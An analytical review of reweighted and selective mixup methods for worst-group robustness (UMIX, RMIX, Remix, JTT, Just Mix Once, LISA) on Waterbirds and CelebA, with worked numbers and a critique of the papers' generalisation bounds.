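The weights might keep their effect in these experiments for other reasons. The Waterbirds runs used a weight decay of 1, which is as strong as the L2 penalty that made Group DRO effective on the same dataset. Choosing the final model by worst-group validation accuracy is also a form of early stopping. A direct test would repeat Byrd and Lipton's experiment with weighted mixed examples, but neither the UMIX paper nor the RMIX paper does this.

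### Partners come from the unweighted data

The identity that rewrites mixup as training on each example's own label, with its input moved towards a random partner, also holds with weights. Each weight stays with its example when i and j swap names, so the same steps give

weighted mixup loss = (1/n) Σ w_i E[ℓ(λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j, y_i)], with λ from Beta(α + 1, α)

The weight w_i multiplies the average over partners, and the partner j is still drawn uniformly from the training set. In the last line of the corresponding derivation in the UMIX appendix, the partner is instead drawn from a weighted distribution. This looks like a mistake, because the double sum above it gives every partner the same probability.

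With this formula, a group's labels make up the same share of the loss as they would under ordinary importance weighting. If all 56 waterbirds on land had a weight of 41 and every other image had a weight of 1, the group's share of the loss would rise from 1.2% to about a third. But the blends are the same as in plain mixup, so images from this group still mix almost entirely with majority images. Han and colleagues write that RMIX explores the surroundings of minority examples more, but it gives more weight to blends near those examples without generating more of them.

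If examples were instead resampled before mixing, so that every draw picked each of the four groups with equal probability, a quarter of the partners of a waterbird on land would come from its own group and another quarter would be waterbirds on water. Half of the partners would then share its label, compared with 23% in UMIX, so fewer of its blends would have conflicting labels. The disadvantage is that the same pairs would repeat more often. The 56 images of waterbirds on land form only 1,540 pairs among themselves but about 265,000 with the rest of the training set, and drawing evenly from the groups concentrates the blends on fewer of these pairs.

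### Weights from known groups

RMIX uses the same loss as UMIX and adds a way to set the weights when group labels are available. Every example in a group with n_g training examples has the weight

w = exp(C / √n_g)

where C is a tuned constant. The term C/√n_g is the one that Sagawa and colleagues added to each group's loss in Group DRO. It reflects the idea that the gap between training and test performance shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Putting it in the exponent resembles Group DRO's own weight update.

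The RMIX paper gives no value for C, although the choice matters a lot. The table shows Waterbirds weights relative to the largest group's.

| Group | Images | Inverse frequency | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 35.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.3 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 19 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 62 | 1.12 | 3.2 | 62 |

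With C = 1, the weights are almost equal. At C ≈ 35.4, the ratio of the smallest group's weight (56 images) to the largest group's (3,498 images) is the same as under inverse-frequency weighting, but the groups in between get much less weight. Above this value, the smallest group's weight rises quickly, reaching 340 times the largest group's at C = 50.

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on the groups' proportions, while RMIX's also depend on their absolute sizes. The smallest and largest groups in CelebA, with 1,387 and 71,629 images, have an inverse-frequency ratio of 52, close to that of Waterbirds. With C = 35.4, their RMIX weights differ by a factor of only 2.3. This small difference makes sense if the aim is to counter overfitting, since 1,387 images are harder to memorise than the 56 in the smallest Waterbirds group. It is too small if the aim is to make the groups count equally,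 and C has to be tuned again for each dataset.

The group-aware version also requires defining the groups. Han and colleagues use the 30 tissue slides in the training data as the groups for Camelyon17, and five regions of the world for FMoW, a collection of satellite images.

### Tilting only the label

Research on class imbalance, where the majority and minority are whole classes and there is usually no spurious feature, had already produced methods that combine mixup with rebalancing. *Remix* (Chou, Chang and colleagues, 2020) blends the inputs as usual and changes only the label, using two constants, κ and τ. If one class has at least κ times as many training examples as the other, and the larger class supplies less than a share τ of the image, the blend gets the smaller class's label alone. Otherwise, it keeps the ordinary mixup label.

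Chou and colleagues set κ to 3 and τ to 0.5 in Remix. A 60% minority blend then gets a 100% minority label, while a 10% minority blend keeps its 10% minority label. UMIX would give the second blend an 82% minority label if the minority example had a weight of 41 and the majority example a weight of 1. Chou and colleagues included τ to avoid labelling an image as the minority class when most of it shows something else, because moving the decision boundary too far would hurt the majority classes.

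Remix corrects class imbalance only weakly. When λ is uniform, as in the Remix experiments on CIFAR, and the two mixed examples come from different classes, plain mixup gives the smaller class half of the label on average and Remix gives it 62.5%. A small class's share of all labels therefore rises by at most a quarter relative to plain mixup. Even τ = 1, which gives the smaller class the whole label in every such pair, would only double its share. Class sizes in some of the Remix training sets differed by a factor of 100.

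Perhaps for this reason, Remix worked best with importance weights. Chou and colleagues tested two kinds of imbalance, a "long tail" in which class sizes decline gradually and a "step" in which half the classes are small. The table gives accuracy on balanced validation data when the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest.

| Training | CIFAR-10, long tail | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long tail | CIFAR-100, step |
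|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9% | 64.2% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Weights late in training, no mixing | 74.9% | 71.6% | 40.7% | 41.1% |
| Plain mixup | 73.1% | 65.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Remix | 75.4% | 69.0% | 41.9% | 40.0% |
| Remix, weights throughout | 75.1% | 68.7% | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Remix, weights late in training | 79.8% | 77.9% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

Adding weights from the start did not help Remix on CIFAR-10 and seriously hurt it on CIFAR-100. Adding them only after the second cut in the learning rate gave the best results in the table. UMIX applies its weights throughout, but on easier tasks with two classes. The drop to 17.4% shows that weights can still have a large effect after 300 epochs of training on mixed examples. Mixing may not be the reason, since a weighted loss without mixing did almost as badly (19.8%).

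Much of the gain doesn't depend on tilting the labels toward the minority class. In a separate comparison with a different network, plain mixup with weights applied late in training reached 81.1% accuracy on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on the step version, while Remix with late weights reached 81.6% and 79.4%. When Chou and colleagues varied τ, accuracy rose from 76.1% at τ = 0, where Remix is the same as plain mixup, to at most 77.8%.

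Remix would need changes to protect groups. The Waterbirds dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, just over the threshold, so Remix would favour all waterbirds. In a blend of a waterbird on water and a landbird on water, it would favour the waterbird, which is from the majority group. Comparing group sizes instead of class sizes would fix that case. But no rule that changes only labels can affect a blend of two waterbirds, which share a label, whereas UMIX still raises the blend's weight.

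*Mix from Failure* (2024), a later method for long-tailed data, also mixes inputs and labels in different proportions but replaces the threshold with a gradual adjustment. Its label interpolates between an ordinary random mixture and one that accounts for the imbalance between the two classes.

### Changing the partners

Galdran, Carneiro and González Ballester (2021), in *Balanced-MixUp for Highly Imbalanced Medical Image Classification*, change which examples are paired, without changing the loss or the labels. One example in each pair is a random draw from the training data. The other comes from a class-balanced draw, which picks a class with equal probability and then an example from it.

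They draw λ from Beta(α, 1), with α between 0.1 and 0.3, and say that the normal example gets more weight to prevent overfitting of the minority classes. But their printed formula gives it less weight, because it multiplies the normal example by λ, which averages only 9% at α = 0.1 and 23% at α = 0.3. The formula probably swaps the two examples, since they also say that minority classes get more weight as α grows, which is true only if λ multiplies the balanced example.

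On that reading, the correction is small. With five classes and α = 0.1, a class with 2% of the training data would get 0.91 × 2% + 0.09 × 20% = 3.6% of the labels. At α = 0.3, it would get about 6%. Class-balanced sampling alone would give it 20%.

Galdran and colleagues tested Balanced-MixUp on retinal photographs in five grades of disease and on images of the digestive tract in 23 classes. On the retinal images, the main score measured agreement with the correct grades, where 100 is perfect. A large network scored 80.2 with normal sampling, 74.5 with class-balanced sampling and 80.8 with Balanced-MixUp at α = 0.2. On the digestive-tract images, a small network's accuracy averaged over the classes was 62.1% with normal sampling, 61.8% with class-balanced sampling and 64.8% with Balanced-MixUp at α = 0.3. The larger network had lower class-averaged accuracy on these images with almost every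 method, which Galdran and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting of minority classes.

Balanced sampling without mixing was thus worse than no balancing, while a small amount of it combined with mixing gave modest gains. The experiments do not show how much of these gains came from mixing and how much from the gentler balancing, because they include no run with plain mixup. The only comparably gentle rebalancing tested without mixing was sampling by the square root of class size, which came within 0.3 points of Balanced-MixUp's best score for the small network on the retinal images.

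## How are minority examples found when nobody has labelled the groups?

RMIX can compute importance weights from group sizes, but only if every training example has a group label. Without these labels, most methods use the mistakes of a model trained with ordinary ERM to find minority examples. They assume that the model misclassifies minority examples more often, so a misclassified training example is more likely than a random one to come from a minority group.

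ERM shows this pattern on new images. In *Just Train Twice*, it correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only about 73% of each minority group. But finding minority examples requires errors on the training data, where a large network eventually makes almost none. Researchers therefore keep the first model from overfitting the minority groups by stopping its training early, adding a strong L2 penalty, or both.

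### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network with ERM for T epochs and collects the training examples it misclassifies into an error set. A second network then trains on each example in the error set many times per epoch and on every other example once. On Waterbirds, the first network trains for 60 epochs and the second repeats each error 100 times per epoch. On CelebA, the first trains for one epoch and the second repeats each error 50 times. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high for T between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range, where the error set was less informative.

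On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the errors, compared with 1.2% of the training data. On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men. *Just Train Twice* also reports how over-represented each group was among the errors. Multiplying this figure by the group's share of the training data gives its approximate share of the error set.

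| Dataset | Group | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 14.1% | 76% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired people | 85.1% | 14% |

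More than half of the Waterbirds errors and three-quarters of the CelebA errors come from a group in which the spurious feature points to the correct label. These images all have the rarer label. The pattern is more extreme in CivilComments, where all eight groups of toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and all the non-toxic groups were almost absent from the error set. The first network must have labelled nearly all of these comments non-toxic, so its errors identified the toxic class but gave almost no information about the groups within it.

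Finding the rarer class is still useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, a drop within sampling error. JTT therefore seems to work by changing group proportions, and it matters little which members of a group it picks.

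The error set also has to stay fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when the second network's own errors replaced the set every 10 epochs, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50 epochs. Methods that always upweight the examples with the highest current loss have the same problem. For example, CVaR DRO at times upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

### The UMIX score

UMIX also fixes its weights before the main training, but it bases them on errors over several epochs. Han and colleagues store the ERM network's predicted class for every training example after each epoch. An example's score u is the fraction of wrong predictions among the T starting at epoch T_s, and its weight is w = ηu + c, with c = 1.

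Suppose the first network classifies a photograph of a blond man as dark, dark, blond, dark and blond over five epochs. Three of the five predictions are wrong, so u = 0.6. With the CelebA setting of η = 50, the weight is 50 × 0.6 + 1 = 31. JTT would put the blond man in its error set if it stopped after the fourth epoch but not if it stopped after the third or fifth, so counting over several epochs makes the result less dependent on the stopping time. (As printed, the formula for u adds up T + 1 predictions and divides by T, which is presumably a slip.)

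| Dataset | First epoch counted (T_s) | Epochs counted (T) | η | L2 penalty (weight decay) of the first network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50 | 50 | 80 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0 | 5 | 50 | 0.1 |
| CivilComments | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Camelyon17 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.01 |

Han and colleagues count from the start of training on three of the four datasets, and on the fourth they start later to avoid the inaccurate early predictions.

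The first network still makes errors on Waterbirds after 50 epochs because of the strong penalty shown in the last column. In the Group DRO experiments, ERM with a penalty this strong reached only 35.7% training accuracy on the worst group. If UMIX's first network did equally badly on waterbirds on land, their average u would be about 0.64 and their average weight about 52. With an ordinary penalty, the network might have memorised these images by epoch 50, and their weights would then be close to 1.

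Han and colleagues describe u as a measure of uncertainty. Ideally, they would sample many models from the Bayesian posterior (the range of models that fit the data) and count how many misclassify the example. Training that many networks takes a lot of compute, so they use successive epochs of a single run instead. They also cite earlier findings that networks learn easy examples sooner and are more likely to forget hard ones. But successive epochs are much more alike than independently trained networks, so 50 epochs provide less information than 50 separate runs would.

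### Does the score find minority groups?

Han and colleagues present their evidence mostly as graphs. Density plots of u for Waterbirds and CelebA show much higher average scores in the minority groups than in the majority groups. Their "four moons" simulation has four crescent-shaped groups of different sizes, two for each label. In this simulation, they judged that the scores from one training run separated the groups better than scores from several independently trained models. This is surprising because the method is meant to approximate such an ensemble, and they do not explain the result.

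Training accuracy also differed by group. On CelebA, accuracy on the two dark-haired groups soon passed 95%, accuracy on blond women rose slowly to about 84%, and accuracy on blond men stayed lowest. On Waterbirds, the network was more likely to misclassify an image it had earlier classified correctly if the image came from one of the hard groups.

These results support the premise, but they don't show how much of the extra weight goes to minority examples, because neither the UMIX nor the RMIX paper reports precision or recall. The CelebA accuracies allow a rough estimate. A group's total extra weight is η times its average number of errors per epoch. Accuracy on the 22,880 blond women is at most 84%, so they account for at least 3,660 errors per epoch, while the 1,387 blond men account for at most 1,387. Blond women as a group therefore receive at least 2.6 times as much extra weight as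 blond men. As with JTT, much of the extra weight goes to the rarer class, although each blond man still has a higher weight on average.

### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example can score as high as a minority example. If a photograph of a dark-haired woman is labelled "blond", a network that correctly predicts "not blond" will be counted as wrong at every epoch, and the photograph will get a weight of 51, the highest possible on CelebA. If 1% of CelebA's 162,770 training labels were wrong, about 1,630 photographs would be mislabelled, which is more than the number of photographs of blond men.

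Han and colleagues assume that the training data contain no label noise, because noisy and minority examples are usually too hard to tell apart. They list as a limitation that UMIX may focus too much on noisy examples, and they did not test the method with corrupted labels.

Plain mixup makes random labels harder to memorise, but the weights may undo some of this protection because they shift a blend's label towards the heavier example. If a mislabelled image with weight 51 makes up 10% of a blend and an image with weight 1 makes up the rest, the mislabelled image supplies 85% of the label. The wrong label then spreads to blends that mostly show something else.

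One remedy is to remove outliers from the training set before reweighting, as Chen (2022) did in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*. This revealed annotation errors among the examples that JTT would have upweighted, and accuracy was similar to or better than JTT's. But minority examples can also look like outliers, so the filter could discard the images that the method is meant to find.

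### Just Mix Once

A list of likely minority examples can also determine which examples to mix. *Just Mix Once*, by Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, finds an error set the same way as JTT, then blends each example in the set with one from outside it that has the same label. The blend keeps that label. A waterbird on land might be mixed with a waterbird on water, giving a waterbird on a background between the two. Because the background varies while the label stays the same, the background becomes less useful for prediction. The method has no importance weights or repetition count to tune.

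Giannone and colleagues' method did worse than JTT when the mixing proportions were uniformly distributed. For half of the epochs on the two image datasets, they therefore drew the proportion from Beta(2, 5), which averages 29%. They say this favours blends closer to the minority example. Their printed formula does the opposite, because it multiplies the minority example by the smaller proportion. The formula probably has the two proportions swapped.

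| Dataset | JTT, worst-group accuracy | Just Mix Once, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 72.5% |

None of these differences is larger than the sampling error that the sizes of the test groups would lead one to expect.

The error set behind the Waterbirds results was far from accurate. After 60 epochs, it contained only 110 of the 240 minority images, along with 128 majority images. Giannone and colleagues also tried a perfect list, containing every example whose attribute conflicts with its label. With this list, Just Mix Once reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while JTT fell to 75.9% and 57.2%. Giannone and colleagues attribute JTT's fall to repeating the minority examples too often.

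The contents of the list may also explain the result. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female, so the examples that conflict with this pattern include all the dark-haired women, the largest group in the data. Repeating them worsens the imbalance between dark and blond hair. On Waterbirds, the perfect list omits the waterbirds on water, and removing these from the error set had already hurt performance. Upweighting a more accurate list of minority examples therefore does not always work better.

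### Methods that do not rely on errors

Group-robust Sample Reweighting (ICLR 2025) learns the weights instead of inferring them from mistakes. It uses a small set of examples with group labels and adjusts the weights of training examples without group labels to improve the model's results on that set. It chooses the adjustments with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example counted slightly more. Retraining only the network's last layer keeps the computation manageable. In principle, such a method can give a mislabelled example a low weight, because fitting that example does not help any group in the labelled set.

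*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how typical each training example is of its class. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and a class's prototype is the average of its examples' lists, rescaled to length 1. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype. A waterbird on land with a similarity of 0.6 to the waterbird prototype and 0.7 to the landbird prototype has a margin of −0.1.

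ProME splits the training data at the median margin and penalises the network for relying on patterns that work differently in the two halves. If the network classifies every training example correctly, a set of its errors would be empty, but the low-margin half would not. The split is coarse, though. Minority groups make up 5% of the Waterbirds data, so they can make up at most about 10% of the low-margin half. Mislabelled examples would probably end up there too.

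The next stage uses group labels. ProME refits the last layer of each saved version of the network on validation data with equally represented groups, then keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Wang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 87.0% averaged over their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. They took the earlier results from other papers with different experimental protocols, which may explain part of the difference.

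### Group labels in the validation set

JTT and UMIX both train without group labels but normally use them to choose a model. *Just Train Twice* and Han and colleagues each tested choosing the model by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Dataset | Worst-group test accuracy, chosen by worst group | Worst-group test accuracy, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
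| JTT | CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| UMIX | Waterbirds | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| UMIX | CelebA | 85.3% | 84.6% |

UMIX appears to need the labels much less. Its drop on CelebA amounts to about one photograph in a group of 180, and both of its drops are within sampling error. But the two methods were tested differently. The JTT test repeated the whole search for settings, including the L2 penalty and the number of epochs, for the best average accuracy, which typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. For UMIX, the only change Han and colleagues describe is in which epoch's network they saved.

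According to both papers, an automatic search tuned the other settings, such as η, "based on validation performance", but neither specifies whether this means average or worst-group accuracy. The UMIX paper lists only one set of settings per dataset, and the CelebA results suggest that group labels played a part in choosing them. ERM's average accuracy there is 94.9%, while UMIX's is 90.4% even when average accuracy decides which epoch to save. A search for the highest average accuracy would have favoured weights close to 1, if it could try them, and would have been unlikely to settle on η = 50. The small drops therefore show that UMIX can choose a stopping time without group labels, but not that it can do without them altogether.

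Waterbirds is also a lenient test because its validation set is balanced. Minority groups make up half of that set, so a plain average over it rewards accuracy on them without group labels. They would make up only 5% of a validation set with the same proportions as the training data.

Giannone and colleagues tested a version of Just Mix Once that used no group labels. They built error sets on Waterbirds after 20, 40 and 60 epochs and chose the final networks by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9%, 83.0% and 82.2%, respectively. The 40-epoch version also had the highest average accuracy, so a developer without group labels could have picked it. But two of the three candidates came from a range already known to work from tuning JTT with group labels, which a developer with a new dataset would not have as a guide.

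A small number of group labels may be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy when tuned on a tenth of the validation set, about 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set, 993 images, gave 82.2%, no worse than the full set. Developers still have to know which attribute to label. If they don't suspect that the background matters, they won't label it, and they can't use worst-group accuracy to choose a model.

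## What does the theory of reweighted mixup prove?

Besides testing UMIX in experiments, Han and colleagues prove a limit on how much higher a model's weighted loss can be on new data than on its training data. They compare this limit with one for weighted ERM (importance weighting without mixing) and conclude that mixing gives a tighter limit.

### The bound

The theorem covers generalised linear models. These use the input only through a score θ·x, and their loss is A(θ·x) − y θ·x for some function A. Logistic regression is the case A(s) = ln(1 + e^s). All examples in group g share a weight w_g. The generalisation gap is

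gap = E[w ℓ(θ; x, y)] − (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

where E averages over the whole training distribution and the sum runs over the n training examples. A model that memorises its training data has a large gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ K √(rank(Σ_X)/n) + B √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The constant K is 2 L L_A times the larger of (γ/ρ)^(1/4) and (γ/ρ)^(1/2), where L_A is the steepest slope of A, and γ and ρ come from the proof. L and B are also constants. The matrix Σ_X is the sum over groups of k_g w_g E_g[x xᵀ], where E_g[x xᵀ] contains the average product of every pair of features in group g.

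The rank of Σ_X is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. The inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have three features, but the third is always the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. For weighted ERM, Han and colleagues replace the UMIX term √(rank(Σ_X)/n) with √(d/n), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features and a rank of 100, the UMIX term would be about a third as large if the constants were equal.

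### How the proof works

The proof starts by approximating the weighted mixup loss. If the inputs average zero, it is roughly the weighted ERM loss plus

(C/2n) [Σ w_i A″(θ·x_i)] θᵀΣ_Xθ

In this penalty, C depends on the distribution of the mixing proportion, and A″ is the curvature of A. For logistic regression, A″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The factor θᵀΣ_Xθ is a weighted average of the squared scores, so the penalty discourages spread-out scores, as it does in plain mixup. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that a similar approximation for unweighted mixup stayed close to the true mixup loss on a simulated dataset of two crescents, both for logistic regression and for a two-layer network.

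Training with a penalty should keep the penalty small, so Han and colleagues consider only models for which E[w A″(θ·x)] θᵀΣ_Xθ is at most γ, a constant whose value they do not derive.

They then measure how flexible this restricted set of models is by its Rademacher complexity. Each training example gets a random sign ξ_i, +1 or −1, and the match between a model's scores and the signs is (1/n) Σ ξ_i θ·x_i. The Rademacher complexity is the best match any model in the set achieves, averaged over random draws of the signs. A set that can match random signs can also memorise, and a standard theorem shows that low complexity implies a small generalisation gap.

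The complexity bound depends on the rank r through the length of the inputs. If the inputs are rescaled to have an average square of 1 in each of the r directions in which they vary, their average squared length is r. The sum of n inputs with random signs then has a typical length of √(nr), and dividing by n gives √(r/n). A limit on the average squared score also limits the length of θ in the rescaled coordinates, so the complexity is at most this limit on length times √(r/n).

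One more assumption is needed because the penalty limits the squared scores only if the curvature A″ is not too small. Han and colleagues assume that the data are "ρ-retentive", meaning that

(E[A″(θ·x)])² ≥ ρ min{1, E[(θ·x)²]}

for some ρ between 0 and 1/2. They note that this holds when the parameters are bounded.

The proof relies heavily on this assumption. In the two-example classifier with inputs −1 and +1, the penalty is proportional to a² p(1 − p), where a is the slope. This quantity peaks at about 0.44 when a ≈ 2.4 and falls to 0.005 at a = 10, because the loss has almost no curvature when the model is very confident. A limit on the penalty alone would therefore allow arbitrarily steep models. The retentive assumption allows a slope of 10 only if ρ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes (γ/ρ)^(1/2) about 1,500 even with γ as low as 0.005. The real mixup loss penalises steep models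 and held the slope at about 3.5 in this example, but the approximation in the proof misses that effect. The effect of importance weights also fades in steep models.

### Slips in the proof and the extension to CutMix

The last steps of the UMIX proof contain two slips. In one, the final line has rank(Σ_X) where the line before it implies √rank(Σ_X). This looks like a misprint, since the lemma itself has the square root.

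The other slip is that the proof combines the matrix Σ_X, which includes the weights, with averages over unweighted examples. In one place it replaces the unweighted average of the squared scores with θᵀΣ_Xθ. This assumes the weighted quantity is no larger, but it can be larger when weights exceed 1.

This slip can be fixed because UMIX's weights are all at least 1, so any upper bound on the weighted penalty also holds for the unweighted one. The weighted and unweighted matrices have the same rank, so the proof can use the unweighted matrix throughout and reach the same formula. The unweighted matrix also fits the algorithm better, because UMIX draws mixing partners uniformly.

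The constant C is a more serious problem because it is infinite unless α is above 1. The same condition applies to the short formula for plain mixup. UMIX used α = 0.5 on every dataset except CelebA, where it blended images with CutMix, and this proof does not cover CutMix. The approximation therefore does not apply to any of the four experiments as run, even ignoring their use of deep networks.

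Han and colleagues address both points in the RMIX paper. They describe blending with a mask M that has one entry per feature. Every entry equals λ in plain mixup, while in CutMix each entry is 1 or 0, depending on which image supplies the pixel. They also rescale blends by the average of λ instead of its value in each blend, which keeps the coefficient finite for every α.

The mask adds a second matrix, Σ_X^(M) = E[(1 − M) Σ_X (1 − M)ᵀ]. It shrinks each entry of Σ_X according to how often the partner image supplies both features. Neighbouring pixels usually come from the same image in CutMix, so their entries shrink less than those of distant pixels. In plain mixup, all entries shrink equally. The steps of the proof lead to a bound with the factor

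√tr((Σ_X^(M))⁻¹ Σ_X) + √rank(Σ_X)

in place of √rank(Σ_X), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the inverse covers only the directions in which the data vary. For plain mixup with α = 0.5, the trace is eight times the rank, so the factor is about 3.8 √rank(Σ_X). With equal constants elsewhere, this is below weighted ERM's √d only if the rank is less than about a fifteenth of d.

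Partway through, the RMIX proof multiplies the input by its importance weight. The algorithm never does this, and the factor later disappears. The proof's retentive assumption also omits the "min{1, ·}" and requires (E[A″])² to be at least ρ E[(θ·x)²]. In logistic regression, A″ is at most 1/4, so the assumption limits the average squared score to 1/(16ρ), even without mixup. A model trained by weighted ERM that met this assumption would also have a rank-based bound.

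### What the bound implies for minority groups

Han and colleagues write in the RMIX paper that tuning the group weights can improve the bound. But the weights cannot change the rank of Σ_X, because a direction is missing from Σ_X only if no group varies in it, and multiplying the groups' matrices by positive numbers does not change that. The rank term in the UMIX bound comes from the mixing penalty and would be the same with equal weights. The trace in the RMIX bound does not depend on the weights for plain mixup either. It can depend on them for CutMix, but the theorem does not identify weights that would lower it.

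Larger weights loosen the bound. The loss on an example with a weight of 81, the maximum on Waterbirds, changes 81 times as fast as an unweighted loss and has 81 times the range, so L and B must grow with the largest weight. ResNet-50, the network used on Waterbirds, passes 2,048 features to its last layer. If these features have full rank, the square root in the bound is √(2,048/4,795), or about 0.65. Multiplying by 2 and by 81 gives more than 100, while a model that predicts 50% for every image has a weighted loss of at most 56. The bound is then uninformative unless the factor that depends on γ and ρ is very small.

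The comparison with weighted ERM is also doubtful. Han and colleagues state the √(d/n) term without deriving it. If the inputs vary in only r directions, a linear model using r coordinates can make all the same predictions as one using the original coordinates. Applying the weighted ERM bound in those r coordinates gives √(r/n), the same rate as UMIX. The mixing penalty still has an advantage over a limit on the length of θ, because it limits the scores directly and so does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

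When the rank equals d, even the stated advantage disappears. Rank counts every direction in which the data vary, however slightly, so a little independent noise in every feature makes it full. The linear model that Sagawa and colleagues used to explain memorisation has many such noise features. Its rank is full and it has more features than examples, so √(rank(Σ_X)/n) exceeds 1. The theorem therefore offers no improvement in the setting that best explains why large models overfit minority groups.

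The bound also applies to a weighted average, not the worst group. If the weights give four groups equal shares, an average gap of 0.05 could come from a gap of 0.20 on one group and none on the others. The theorem assumes that weights are fixed and that all members of a group share the same one. This fits group-aware RMIX, but UMIX calculates a separate weight for each example from errors on the same training data.

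A method with a smaller upper limit on the gap can still have a larger gap. For example, one method could have a limit of 0.5 and a true gap of 0.3, while another has a limit of 0.7 and a true gap of 0.1. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new data, because a strong mixing penalty can raise the training loss.

### Worst-group error in last-layer retraining

In *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) calculated worst-group error directly for a pretrained network with only its final linear layer retrained. They compared ERM with subsampling, importance weighting and a form of selective mixup that blends two examples with the same label but different backgrounds. Unlike UMIX and RMIX, this mixup uses no importance weights.

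Their main result assumes squared loss and four groups, formed by two classes and two backgrounds, with these properties:

- The features in each group follow a normal distribution, with a separate mean for each group and the same covariance for all.
- The classes are equally common, and each of the two minority groups has a share π₀ of the data.
- The difference between the class means is the same on both backgrounds.
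- The class difference and the background difference are perpendicular, once distances are measured relative to the noise.

Write D for the distance between the classes and S for the distance between the backgrounds, both in standard deviations of the noise. With unlimited data, subsampling, importance weighting and selective mixup all have a worst-group error of Φ(−D/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. ERM's worst-group error is

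Φ((cS² − D²) / (2√(D² + c²S²))), with c = (1 − 4π₀) / (1 + 2π₀(1 − 2π₀)S²)

The number c measures how much the classifier relies on the background. It is zero when the groups are equal (π₀ = 1/4) and positive when they are not. All three corrections bring it to zero. Mixup does so because each blend takes, on average, half its features from each background, so the background no longer differs between the classes. In Welfert and colleagues' simulation, each minority group had 1/64 of the data, D was about 5.6 and S was about 7.9. With these values, the formulas give a worst-group error of 0.3% for the three corrections and 19% for ERM.

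Blending therefore has no advantage over weighting in this model. But the result assumes unlimited data and a fixed number of features, so the classifier cannot memorise examples and the importance weights keep their effect. The result does not show whether mixup restores the effect of importance weighting in over-parameterised models.

Welfert and colleagues also bounded the squared error of the learned parameters for n examples and p features. The bound is of order p/n for importance weighting, p/n_min for subsampling and p log(n)/n + p/n_min for mixup, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. If the group proportions stay fixed, weighting's apparent advantage over subsampling is only a constant factor, because n_min is a constant fraction of n, and the bounds do not track such constants. In the simulation, all the methods converged at similar rates, although subsampling had a higher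 worst-group error than the other two corrections when data were very scarce.

They then retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 networks on validation data, using logistic regression with a strong penalty instead of squared loss. One dataset, CMNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour matches the class 90% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
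|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.9% | 43.3% | 85.5% |
| Subsampling | 93.0% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| Importance weighting | 94.6% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Selective mixup | 93.8% | 77.1% | 90.0% |

The three corrections perform almost equally on Waterbirds, as the theory predicts. Their 3.6-point spread on CelebA is close to the sampling error for about 180 test images. ERM does fairly well on Waterbirds because the balanced validation set leaves little spurious correlation to remove.

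## Does choosing which examples to mix help because of the mixing?

In the experiments of Welfert and colleagues, selective mixup did about as well as importance weighting and subsampling without using any weights. Its best-known form is LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation), which Yao and colleagues developed. LISA blends inputs and labels as plain mixup does but restricts the choice of partner. It has two rules:

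- same label, different attribute, such as a landbird on land with a landbird on water
- same attribute, different label, such as a landbird on land with a waterbird on land

At each training step, LISA picks one of its two rules at random. On Waterbirds and CelebA it picks each with equal probability, while on CivilComments it always uses the first. Yao and colleagues found that the first rule helps more when the attribute has many values, and the second helps more when the spurious correlation is strong.

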